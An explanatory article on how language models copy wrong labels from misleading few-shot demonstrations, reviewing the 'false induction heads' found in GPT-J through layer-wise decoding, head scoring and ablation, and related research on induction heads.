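# Attention heads that copy labels from misleading in-context demonstrations

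## False labels in a prompt, and how attention can copy them

A language model can pick up a task from a handful of worked examples in its prompt, and when those examples carry wrong labels the model tends to give wrong labels itself. The effect appears in something as plain as a prompt for sorting film reviews, here with the two labels swapped throughout:

```
A warm and funny film. Sentiment: Negative
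Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: Positive
The whole cast is a delight. Sentiment:
```

The last review is positive, but the pattern of the prompt suggests that the next word is "Negative". The more swapped examples the prompt contains, the more the model's prediction shifts toward the pattern. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, traced part of this shift to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in a text to another. They called these few heads false induction heads. Later work, some of it from 2026, gives reasons to doubt that so few components can account for the whole effect.

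Film reviews stand in here for more important cases. Halawi and colleagues had in mind models such as Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, which is more likely to produce insecure or badly written code when the prompt contains such code. The model picks up the programmer's mistakes along with what the programmer wants to build. In classification, copied mistakes are easy to count because every input has one accepted label.

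"False" here means false by the ordinary meaning of the label words. A prompt with consistently swapped labels may be redefining them, in which case a model that answers "Negative" has correctly followed the new definition. But people also make mistakes consistently (a beginner may use the wrong method name every time), and a prompt full of consistent mistakes looks just like one that sets up a new convention. The swapped prompt is useful for research because the examples and the ordinary meaning of the words lead to different answers, so an experimenter can see which one the model follows.

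### What an attention head does

Researchers call this way of using a model few-shot prompting, or in-context learning. Each worked example, an input with its label, is a demonstration, and the unlabelled input at the end is the query. The model's weights don't change. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the experimenter compares the probabilities of the label tokens, here "Positive" and "Negative".

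The models in question are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector and send the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds its result to them, so each position holds the sum of its original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and layers influence one another only through what they add to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

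A layer holds two sorts of component. The MLPs, small feed-forward networks, work on each position by itself. Attention heads move information between positions, and a model of the size at issue here has several hundred of them. What one head adds at position *i* is

output(*i*) = W_O · Σ_j A(*i*, *j*) · W_V · x(*j*),

where x(*j*) is the residual stream at position *j*, and the weights A(*i*, *j*) run over the current and earlier positions and sum to one. The formula contains two separate operations. The weights A settle where the head looks, and they come from comparing a vector computed at position *i* (the query vector, which has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt) with a vector computed at each position *j* (the key). The matrices W_V and W_O settle what the head copies from there and in what form it writes it.

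Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head attends and what it writes to the output are separate operations. Once the weights are fixed, the effect of attending to a given token depends only on that token. A head may therefore put nearly all its attention on label tokens and still write something that has no bearing on which label the model outputs, so attention patterns alone are weak evidence of copying. They also note that the heads in a layer work in parallel and add their outputs together, so it is meaningful to ask what a single head contributes or what happens without it.

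### From repeated tokens to repeated classes

Some heads combine the two operations into a rule for continuing patterns. Suppose a text mentions "Professor Quillby" once and reaches "Professor" again a page later (treating each word as one token for simplicity). At every position, a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and records which token it was. The position of "Quillby" then holds both the word itself and the information that "Professor" came before it. At the second "Professor", a head in a later layer gives high weight to positions where the recorded token matches the current one. It therefore attends to "Quillby", and its copying operation raises the logit of "Quillby" as the next word.

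The later head is an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on common phrases from the training data. They write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], which holds for any tokens A and B.

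Literal matching is little help with the swapped reviews, though, because the token right before every label is the same colon. A head that matched on the colon alone would attend to all the labels alike, so in a prompt with as many positive as negative labels, it would promote both answers about equally. It could pass on which label is most frequent, but not which kind of review goes with which label.

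That takes a looser match. Olsson and colleagues suggested that in large models the same sort of mechanism completes patterns of the form [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* only resembles A. For this task, A is a review, B is its label, and two reviews are alike if they belong to the same class. At the end of the query about the delightful cast, a head of this type attends to the labels that followed other favourable reviews and promotes them, whether or not they are correct. It therefore promotes "Positive" when the demonstrations are labelled correctly and "Negative" when the labels are swapped.

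Olsson and colleagues reported causal evidence that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in small attention-only models, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Later work has supported the class-matching version. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe heads in three newer models of three to four billion parameters as, in effect, induction heads that match on class.

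### The experiments of 2023

To test how strongly false demonstrations affect ordinary classification tasks, Halawi and colleagues gathered fourteen text-classification datasets. Three concern sentiment (among them SST-2, a standard set of film reviews, and Financial Phrasebank, sentences from business news), and four concern hate speech or a writer's stance on atheism or feminism. Two involve judging whether a pair of sentences means the same thing, two involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, and three involve identifying a topic or type. Each dataset has between two and fourteen classes.

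They also added a toy task called Unnatural, in which the model sorts words into "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal". In the permuted-labels condition, they shifted the classes in a cycle. Within one Unnatural prompt, for example, every vegetable might be labeled "sport", every sport "animal" and every animal "plant/vegetable". These labels are all wrong, but they follow a rule that a model could learn. In the half-correct condition, half the demonstrations had true labels and half had permuted ones. In the random condition, they drew each label independently at random, so no rule connects inputs to labels.

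For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 prompts, each with new demonstrations and a new permutation, and varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 40 (0 to 20 for GPT2-XL, which has a shorter context window). They tested eight pretrained models, from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, and instruction-tuned versions of three of them. The models date from 2019 to 2023, and Llama 2 is the newest. All the figures that follow describe models of that generation, and size alone can change how readily a model follows flipped labels.

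Plain accuracy would have made the comparison harder to interpret. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that reordering the same four demonstrations could raise a small version of GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 from 54.3% to 93.4%. They attributed such swings to the model's tendency, whatever the query, to favour the label that occurs most often in the prompt, labels near the prompt's end, and words that were common in its training text. These biases usually shift all the probabilities in one direction. With one of their prompts, GPT-3 rated so many negative reviews as probably positive that the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced many errors, but a cut-off of 0.68 would have sorted 94% of the reviews correctly.

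Halawi and colleagues therefore report calibrated accuracy. In a task with two classes, an answer counts as right when the true label gets more probability than that label's median across the dataset. Suppose the median probability of "Positive" is 0.68. A positive review that gets 0.75 counts as right, and so does a negative review that gets 0.60, because its 0.40 for "Negative" exceeds the median of 0.32. With *C* classes, the threshold is the (*C* − 1)/*C* quantile instead of the median, so each label exceeds its threshold for one input in *C*. This removes a prompt's overall bias toward particular labels. However, calibrated accuracy measures how well a model's probabilities separate the classes, so a model that printed "Positive" after every review could still score 100%.

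### What false demonstrations do to the answers

The accuracy gap is accuracy with correct demonstrations minus accuracy with false ones. On most datasets, it widens as the prompt includes more demonstrations. For GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the average gap at 40 demonstrations is 0.28 with permuted labels, 0.15 with random labels and 0.12 with half-correct labels. Half-correct prompts have half as many false labels as permuted ones, and their gap is a little under half as large. Halawi and colleagues also tried other proportions of false labels, and the results fell smoothly in between.

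The gap varies a good deal from model to model. These are Halawi and colleagues' averages for three of them, in per cent; each gap is the difference between the two columns.

| Model | Correct demonstrations | Permuted labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 54.2 | 42.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 65.5 | 37.4 | 28.1 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 61.7 | 45.2 | 16.5 |

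GPT-J does best of the three models with correct demonstrations and worst with permuted ones, so it has the largest gap between the two. Much of the later work on single heads uses it. GPT-J is not the largest of the three, but three models are too few to show whether the gap grows or shrinks with model size.

GPT-J's 37.4% accuracy with permuted labels is close to what random guessing would average on these fourteen datasets, which is about 37% given the number of classes in each. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether GPT-J is copying the false labels on some inputs and not on others, or answering at random. A head that copies labels could explain only the first behavior.

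Tasks with more than two classes can distinguish copying from confusion, because they allow more than one wrong answer. If a prompt pairs vegetables with "sport", a copying model will call a beet a sport, while a confused model will call it an animal about as often as a sport. Halawi and colleagues measured how often GPT-J chose the false label that the permutation assigns to the query's class, and divided this by the rate expected from random guessing. Over the nine datasets with three or more classes, this score rose steadily with the number of demonstrations and reached twice its starting value at 40. Confusion alone would not produce such a rise. The score is an average, and a doubling leaves room for many other answers, but a good part of GPT-J's errors match the false labels in the prompt.

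### Why random labels had seemed harmless

A year earlier, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how the text is laid out. Replacing the labels in prompts of 16 demonstrations with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points in nearly every case. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, across six models (each run with two prompting methods) and 26 datasets. On this account, the model links inputs to labels mostly through what it learned in pretraining.

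The two findings are more compatible than they seem, because random labels are a weak test of copying. When a task has two classes, random assignment leaves about half the labels true. A head that attends to the labels of earlier favourable reviews therefore finds "Positive" and "Negative" about equally often, and copying them favours neither answer. Random labels stop the prompt from helping, but they don't push the model towards the wrong answer. Permuted labels do, and they reduce GPT-J's performance by nearly twice as much as random ones.

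Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training in learning from demonstrations, still kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice, but its classification performance dropped by nearly 10%. Even random labels lowered its score on Financial Phrasebank by close to 14 points, the most extreme case they report. So GPT-J, which has the widest gap in the table above, had already stood out in the paper that people cite for the claim that labels hardly matter. Halawi and colleagues present their own result as agreeing with that paper's findings.

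The remaining difference, 10 against 28, probably has several causes. Halawi and colleagues used up to 40 demonstrations where Min and colleagues used 16, and the gap grows with the number of demonstrations. The prompting method also matters. Much of Min and colleagues' evidence on classification comes from the channel method, which measures how probable the input is given each label. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a direct reply to Min and colleagues, reports that this method makes results less sensitive to false labels than asking for the label directly. It also reports that sensitivity was lowest on tasks where the model hardly beat chance even with correct labels. False labels can't lower accuracy much on such tasks, and Min and colleagues note that GPT-J, asked directly, was no better than guessing on many of their classification datasets.

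The effect of false labels also varies widely between datasets. Kim and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of correct labels over 17 datasets and got a slope of about 0.31, meaning that accuracy falls by about a third of a point for each percentage point of labels made false. By that line, going from all true to all false labels would lower accuracy by some 31 points, close to the 28 that Halawi and colleagues measured for GPT-J with different tasks and scoring. But the slopes for single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, and on one hate-speech dataset GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between true and entirely false labels. Averages over such tasks, including those of Halawi and colleagues, are therefore a poor guide to the effect on any one task.

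### Tools for looking inside

None of this shows where in the model the copying happens. To find out, researchers mostly use three techniques, which intervene on the model's computation or read out its intermediate results.

Researchers ablate a component by removing its output, then measure what changes. Halawi and colleagues used zero ablation, which sets the output to zero. Gao and Gao used mean ablation, which sets the output to its average over many prompts. This keeps the residual stream closer to the values that later layers normally receive.

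Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in only one respect, such as a single swapped label. The experimenter records an activation while the model runs on the first prompt, then inserts it at the same place while the model runs on the second. If the model's answer moves toward the one it gave on the first prompt, that activation carries some of the difference between the prompts.

The logit lens computes a prediction from an intermediate layer of the model. Normally the model computes its logits as W_U · LayerNorm(h_L), where h_L is the residual stream after the last layer, LayerNorm is a rescaling step and W_U is the output matrix. The logit lens replaces h_L with h_ℓ, the residual stream after some earlier layer ℓ. The result is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing. The method needs no extra training, but it can only detect what a layer already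 holds in a form the output matrix can decode, and in the early layers of some models the predictions make no sense.

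## From late layers to single heads: how the copying heads are found

To find where the copying happens, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to decode predictions after every layer of eleven models, once with correct demonstrations in the prompt and once with false ones. Accuracy is about the same for both in the early layers, but in later layers it keeps rising with correct demonstrations and falls with false ones. Halawi and colleagues call the layers where the accuracies diverge the critical layers, and locate them by finding the first layer at which the gap reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this is between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In a Pythia model of similar size it is layer 9, and in Llama 2 it is between layers 13 and 17. With false demonstrations, a prediction decoded after GPT-J's sixteenth layer is more accurate than the model's final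 answer on all but one dataset. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking, and it suggests searching for the copying in the later layers.

### Removing late attention or late MLPs

A late layer could lower accuracy because its attention heads bring in false labels from the demonstrations, or because its MLPs change how the model uses information already at the final position. To separate the two, Halawi and colleagues set the output of only the late heads to zero, then of only the late MLPs, and finally removed the late layers altogether. "Late" meant after layer 16 in GPT-J, after layer 30 of 48 in GPT2-XL and after layer 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average calibrated accuracy over the fourteen datasets, in per cent. The standard errors are about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

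| Model | Demonstration labels | Full model | Without late heads | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Permuted | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | Permuted | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT2-XL | Correct | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | Permuted | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

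Removing GPT-J's late heads raises its accuracy under permuted labels by 10.2 points, almost exactly as much as removing the late layers. Removing the late MLPs raises it by about half a point, well within the standard error. When the demonstrations are correct, removing the late heads lowers accuracy by only about one point.

GPT2-XL shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, where removing heads gains 4.1 points and removing MLPs gains 0.9. GPT-NeoX does not show it. Its accuracy under permuted labels drops slightly without late heads and rises slightly without late layers, and both changes are smaller than the standard error. Yet false demonstrations harm GPT-NeoX more than GPT2-XL, so there is a sizeable effect in GPT-NeoX that the late heads don't explain.

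The general claim that late heads are more responsible for overthinking than late MLPs therefore has strong support in one model, some in a second and none in the third. Halawi and colleagues qualify the claim by saying that removing attention matches removing whole layers when overthinking is most pronounced, as in GPT-J. The choice of cut-off may also matter. It was just after the critical layers in GPT-J but at layer 32 in GPT-NeoX, although the curves for the instruction-tuned version of GPT-NeoX diverge at layers 10 to 13. If the original model is similar, its copying heads could lie in the twenty or so layers between that point and the cut-off, which the test did not cover.

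Even in GPT-J, the 192 heads in the twelve late layers together account for only about 40% of the gap between correct and permuted labels. Removing them reduces the gap from 28.1 points to 16.9. MLPs process each position separately, so without the late heads, no more information from the demonstrations can reach the final position after layer 16. The information behind the remaining 16.9 points must have arrived earlier. This fits the definition of the critical layer, by which half of the gap is already present at layer 13 or 14.

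### Three properties of a copying head

Late attention heads do many things besides copying labels, so Halawi and colleagues needed a description narrow enough to pick out the ones that matter. Take a prompt from the toy task Unnatural, with two demonstrations for each class and the labels shifted in a cycle:

```
onions: sport
hockey: animal
horse: plant/vegetable
garlic: sport
tennis: animal
goat: plant/vegetable
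beet:
```

A false induction head must have three properties. It must be label-attending, meaning that at the end of the prompt it attends mostly to the demonstrations' labels and little to the objects, punctuation or instruction. It must be class-sensitive. Since a beet is a vegetable, the head attends to the labels that follow onions and garlic, not to the other four. It must also be label-promoting, meaning that its output raises the probability of the labels it attends to, here "sport".

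A head can have one of these properties without the other. Halawi and colleagues show one head that attends to all the labels regardless of class, and another that responds to the class of the demonstrations but does not attend to their labels. In the beet prompt, the first kind of head could at most copy whichever label is most common. The second might attend to "onions" and "garlic", and copying those words would not help choose among the three labels.

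### The prefix-matching score

To rank the heads, Halawi and colleagues combined the first two properties in one number, the prefix-matching score. For a head *h*, a query *x* and demonstrations (*x*_i, *y*_i), it is

PM(*h*) = Σ_i Att(*x*, *y*_i) · [class(*x*_i) = class(*x*)] − 1/(*C* − 1) · Σ_i Att(*x*, *y*_i) · [class(*x*_i) ≠ class(*x*)].

Att(*x*, *y*_i) is the head's attention from the query to the label of demonstration *i*, and *C* is the number of possible labels. Each square bracket equals one if the statement inside it is true and zero otherwise, so the first sum is the head's total attention to the labels of same-class inputs, and the second is its total attention to the other labels.

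The beet prompt has three possible labels, so the factor in front of the second sum is ½. Here are the scores of four imaginary heads:

| Attention pattern | Each of the 2 labels after vegetables | Each of the 4 other labels | Everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the labels | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 − ½ × 0.40 = 0 |
| Mostly on same-class labels | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 − ½ × 0.20 = 0.50 |
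| On the objects only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Only on other-class labels | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 − ½ × 1.00 = −0.50 |

A head with uniform attention gives twice as much weight to the four other labels as to the two that follow vegetables, so the factor of ½ makes its score zero. The highest possible score is 1, for a head that puts all its attention on same-class labels.

The score also needs to be an average over many prompts, so that a head doesn't score well just for attending to recent labels. A head that always attends to the most recent label would score −0.5 on the beet prompt, where the last demonstration is a goat, and 1 on a prompt where the last demonstration is a vegetable. If the last demonstration belongs to the query's class a third of the time, the head's average score is zero (⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × ½).

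The score merges two properties, so quite different heads can get the same score. A head that puts 20% of its attention on same-class labels and none on the others scores 0.2. A head that puts 40% on same-class labels and another 40% on the others also scores 0.2, although it is far less selective.

Halawi and colleagues averaged each head's score over false Unnatural prompts, then summed the averages within each layer of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. In all three models, the totals are low in the early layers and rise around the layers where the accuracy gap appears. This match suggests a link, because the scores come only from the toy task while the gap is averaged over the other datasets. But it is only a correlation, and a layer's total could come from one head or many. The rise in GPT-NeoX means that it has heads with the right attention pattern, even though removing everything after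 layer 32 had no measurable effect on its accuracy.

Halawi and colleagues then selected the five highest-scoring heads of GPT-J's 448. This rule would return five heads even in a model where no head copies labels, so the selection needed independent checks. The first check was to remove the five heads, which narrowed the accuracy gap by more than a third on average. The second was to examine the heads' outputs.

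### What the five heads write

Attention alone doesn't show whether a head has the third property. To test for it, Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of one head at a time, which shows how much that output alone raises or lowers each token's logit. A head's false label promoting score is the increase in the permuted label's logit minus the increase in the correct label's logit. For the beet prompt, this is the increase for "sport" minus the increase for "plant/vegetable".

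The five heads have an average score of 6.5. Halawi and colleagues also drew 100 random sets of five heads, which averaged −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.41. The chosen heads are about sixteen standard deviations above the random average, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

An advantage of 6.5 in the model's final logits would multiply the odds in favour of the false label by about 665, and the model would hardly ever answer correctly. The score is this high partly because its calculation applies LayerNorm to the head's output alone, as if it were the entire residual stream. In the running model, LayerNorm rescales the sum of several hundred contributions, and the head's output is only one of them. The score therefore shows that these heads write in the direction of the false label, but not how much they contribute to the final answer.

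The random sets are also a fairly weak baseline. Halawi and colleagues describe them only as random, and if they drew them from the whole model, many of the heads came from early layers, which often prepare information for later components and don't directly affect the answer. Gao and Gao use a stricter control, drawing the random heads from the same layers as the heads under study. A gap of sixteen standard deviations would probably remain under that control, but it might shrink. Halawi and colleagues also ran the check only on Unnatural, the task they had used to select the heads, so it doesn't directly show that these heads promote false labels in film reviews or business news.

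An average can hide differences between labels, too. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tests a head's copying separately from its attention, in a small model that learned to copy labels. The experiment forces a head to attend only to the correct earlier token, then records which labels it still gets wrong. The results hint that heads formed later in training specialise in labels that earlier heads copy badly, but the evidence comes from only one head, and the paper presents it as inconclusive. If GPT-J's heads specialise similarly, each might copy some labels well and others hardly at all.

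### What "false" describes

The prefix-matching score depends on the class of each input and the attention to each label, not on what the label is. If every label in the beet prompt were corrected, so that onions and garlic became "plant/vegetable", a head that still gave each of their labels 0.30 of its attention and each of the other labels 0.05 would keep its score of 0.50. If the head's output promotes whatever it attends to, the head would then push the model toward the right answer.

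The output check compares the permuted label with the correct one, but on a false prompt any head that copies the labels of same-class inputs will favour the permuted label. A head can therefore pass both tests without any information about whether a label is true. The word "false" in "false induction head" describes the prompt in which the researchers measured the head, not something the head detects.

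Halawi and colleagues suggested a stronger possibility, that only later layers encode whether a demonstration is correct and that the late heads attend to this feature. This would explain where the accuracy curves diverge and why the heads are late. But matching by class would also depend on earlier layers. Before a head can connect the beet with the onions, those layers have to identify both as vegetables, and the class of the onions has to reach the position of their label. Gao and Gao found heads in the upper layers of newer models that match on class in prompts with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", where there is no false label to detect.

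Halawi and colleagues ran a related test on SST-2, the film-review dataset, replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Accuracy still fell in the later layers when the labels were permuted, but the early layers no longer did better than chance, as they had with the ordinary labels. Halawi and colleagues conclude that the model is doing more than learning a new naming scheme, and that the truth of the labels matters. The result shows that the early layers draw on the ordinary meaning of the label words, which "A" and "B" lack in this task, but not that any head can tell a true label from a false one.

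A half-correct prompt would be a more direct test. Suppose the prompt labels onions "sport" and garlic "plant/vegetable". A head that responds to falsehood should attend more to the first label than to the second, while a head that matches only on class should attend to both equally. The prefix-matching score adds the two attention weights together, so it can't show the difference, but a researcher could easily compare them.

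### Which heads count as induction heads

Whether "false induction heads" are a kind of induction head, as their name implies, depends on which of two common definitions is used. The mechanistic definition, from Elhage and colleagues' work on small attention-only models, requires the two-head circuit of the "Professor Quillby" example, which researchers can recognise from the weights. Olsson and colleagues adopted a behavioural definition because such an analysis is much harder in large models with MLPs. It requires only that a head match prefixes and copy tokens on repeated random text.

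The two can diverge because different mechanisms may produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions. The induction head then shifts each position forward by one to find the token that followed each copy. A head that passes the behavioural test could therefore be using either mechanism, or a more complicated one.

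In practice the behavioural test consists of two scores. For prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and average the attention a head gives, from each token, to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. For copying, they compute how the head's output changes the logits and take the attended token's share of the total increase, on a scale from −1 to 1. Neither score involves classes. Halawi and colleagues also use a score called prefix matching, but it measures something else, so a head could score high on one and low on the other.

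At least one head combines the two abilities. Olsson and colleagues gave a model with 13 billion parameters lines such as "purple frog: 2" and "June grape: 1", where the number stands for one of four templates (a month or a colour, followed by an animal or a fruit). At the colons, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier numbers that followed the same template. It would score between 0.53 and 0.65 under the formula of Halawi and colleagues, depending on how much of the remaining attention went to the other numbers. On repeated random tokens, the same head scored 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying, so it is also an induction head in the behavioural sense.

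A single example can't show how common such heads are, and we have some reason to expect only a partial overlap between induction heads and false induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found most induction heads in the first half of the network in models with 24 and 40 layers, whereas GPT-J's false induction heads are in the second half. The template-matching head doesn't resolve the question, because the paper places it at layer 26 of 40 in the text but at layer 8 in a table.

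Researchers also disagree about how much weight to give to copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that prefix matching alone is enough to identify induction heads. It cites an earlier pruning experiment in which a model's total capacity for copying declined almost linearly from the first heads removed, which suggests that nearly every head copies to some degree. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) supports the opposite view. Its search for the training examples that give rise to induction heads did worse with only a head's attention pattern than with the whole head, including its output.

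These two findings are compatible, because copying may be too common among heads to distinguish induction heads and still be an essential part of what they do. For false labels, though, the copying test is necessary, because the explanation depends on the head adding the false label to the output.

The choice of cut-off also matters. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if it is above the 95th percentile for both prefix matching and copying, which leaves seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. About 51 heads are above the cut-off on each score, so if the scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both by chance. The overlap is therefore larger than chance would predict, but most of the best prefix-matching heads are not among the best copying heads. The paper concludes that its ten highest-ranking "opinion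 heads" are not ordinary induction heads because none of them passes both cut-offs.

Even in a well-studied model, the lists of heads differ between analyses. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compared its ranking with the four induction heads that an earlier analysis had named in GPT-2 small. Only two of the four were among its top heads.

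The boundary between false induction heads and other kinds of head is also blurred. The output of a function-vector head contains a compact description of the task, such as "give the opposite", and can make the model perform that task in an unrelated prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that function-vector heads and induction heads are mostly different heads, with function-vector heads slightly deeper in the network. But in most models the top heads of each type are at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other type's score. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue patterns of abstract variables instead of particular tokens, and finds that their outputs can also be understood as function vectors. False induction heads are therefore better thought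 of as heads that score high on certain measurements than as a separate type.

### Copying tokens, concepts and functions

Heads also differ in what they copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole concepts, meaning words or names that can span several tokens. Suppose a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and the word is about to appear for the second time. A token induction head attends to "w", the next token, while a concept induction head attends to "wing", because models tend to store the meaning of a word at its last token.

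Feucht and colleagues used activation patching to find concept heads. They built a prompt by repeating a sequence of random tokens that ended in a multi-token word. They recorded each head's output just before the word's second appearance, inserted it into a run where the first half of the prompt consisted of unrelated tokens, and measured how much this raised the probability of the word's second token. A head that affects the second token's probability before the first token has appeared is probably carrying the whole word. To find token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the probability of the first one.

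In four models with about seven or eight billion parameters, the two rankings had little overlap, and the scores were uncorrelated. Removing the top-ranked concept heads from Llama 2 hurt its ability to translate words and give synonyms, but it could still copy text exactly. Removing token heads left it able to translate but unable to copy nonsense. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. The separation isn't perfect, since a few heads attend to both the next token and the end of the next word.

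The distinction between tokens and concepts is independent of the one that defines false induction heads. Matching by class determines which label a head attends to, while the token-concept distinction concerns what the head copies from that label. A head that copies the false label "sport" could be copying the token or the concept. If it copies the concept, it should also raise the probability of related words such as "athletics", which would be easy to check.

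Feucht and colleagues found concept heads mainly in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often late. A late position is therefore not evidence that a head does something abstract, which weakens one argument for the view that late heads respond to complex features such as the correctness of an example.

Other late heads attend to earlier answers without copying a token or a concept. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave six models sums in which every answer is one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=. All six picked up the pattern to some extent and answered 7. In the accuracy tests, the required answer never appeared earlier in the prompt, so the models couldn't have copied it.

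Ye and colleagues searched for the responsible heads in Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters, without scoring attention. Working backwards from the model's output, they replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt with ordinary sums and let the change affect only the final logits. If the model's preference moved from 7 back toward 6, the head had contributed to the extra step. Ten heads shifted the preference by more than 2%. Six of them attend from the last equals sign to the answers of earlier sums, so they are label-attending in Halawi and colleagues' sense.

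These heads write something different from what they attend to. When Ye and colleagues added the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones to a prompt that only repeats numbers, the combined effect was to add one. One head contributes by promoting the next number up, another by suppressing the number below, and a third by promoting all larger digits.

This suggests another reading of the evidence from Unnatural, since a cyclic permutation of the classes is also a shift by one. A head could raise "sport" for a beet because it copies the label after the onions, or because it moves every answer one step along the cycle. The false label promoting score would be high in either case. The class-sensitive attention of the five heads favours copying, because a head that applies a general shift would have no particular reason to attend more to the labels of other vegetables. Removing the onions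 and the garlic from the prompt could separate the two explanations. A copying head would then have no vegetable to match, but a head that had picked up the shift from the sports and the animals could still push the model toward "sport".

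## What removing five heads restores, and what it leaves

The five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores make up about 1% of GPT-J's 448 heads. Halawi and colleagues set the output of all five to zero and reran the model on the fourteen datasets to test whether these heads cause wrong answers or merely attend to the labels that lead to those answers. As a control, they did the same with five random heads.

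Removing the chosen heads narrowed the accuracy gap for permuted labels by 38.9% on average, according to the paper's introduction (a later section gives 38.3%). The gap narrowed by 15.1% for half-correct labels, and the fourteen results for random labels average 31.5%. Accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by about 1.3 points. Removing the randomly chosen heads narrowed the gap for permuted labels by only about 4% on average and widened it on four datasets.

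The five heads therefore contribute to the errors in a way that five arbitrary heads don't, but it is harder to tell from the percentages how much they contribute.

### From percentages to points

The percentage compares the accuracy gap after the removal with the gap before it:

reduction = 1 − (gap after) / (gap before).

Shrinking a gap of 0.28 by 38.9% leaves 0.28 × 0.611 = 0.17, so false demonstrations would still lower the model's accuracy by 17 points.

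The remaining gap is a little larger than the average percentage implies. That average gives each dataset the same weight, whether its gap is 6 points or 50, and some of the largest percentages come from datasets with very small gaps. If we average the gaps themselves, the average falls from 28.1 points to about 19, a reduction of about a third.

The table converts the permuted-label results for eight of the datasets into points. The last column gives the gap when Halawi and colleagues removed all 192 heads after layer 16.

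| Dataset | Full model | Without the five chosen heads | Without five random heads | Without all late heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 53.1 | 24.1 | 57.3 | 34.2 |
| Financial Phrasebank (business news) | 40.2 | 27.1 | 37.8 | 17.6 |
| Ethos (hate speech) | 40.2 | 31.8 | 37.8 | 32.6 |
| SICK (inference) | 36.6 | 31.0 | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| DBpedia (topics) | 35.5 | 27.7 | 35.9 | 11.6 |
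| AG News (topics) | 23.5 | 15.9 | 26.1 | 4.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 8.2 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| RTE (inference) | 6.2 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

In all eight rows, removing the chosen heads leaves a smaller gap than removing the random ones. But the datasets rank quite differently by percentage reduction than by points. On RTE the gap shrinks by 95%, or 5.9 points, while on Ethos it shrinks by 21%, or 8.4 points.

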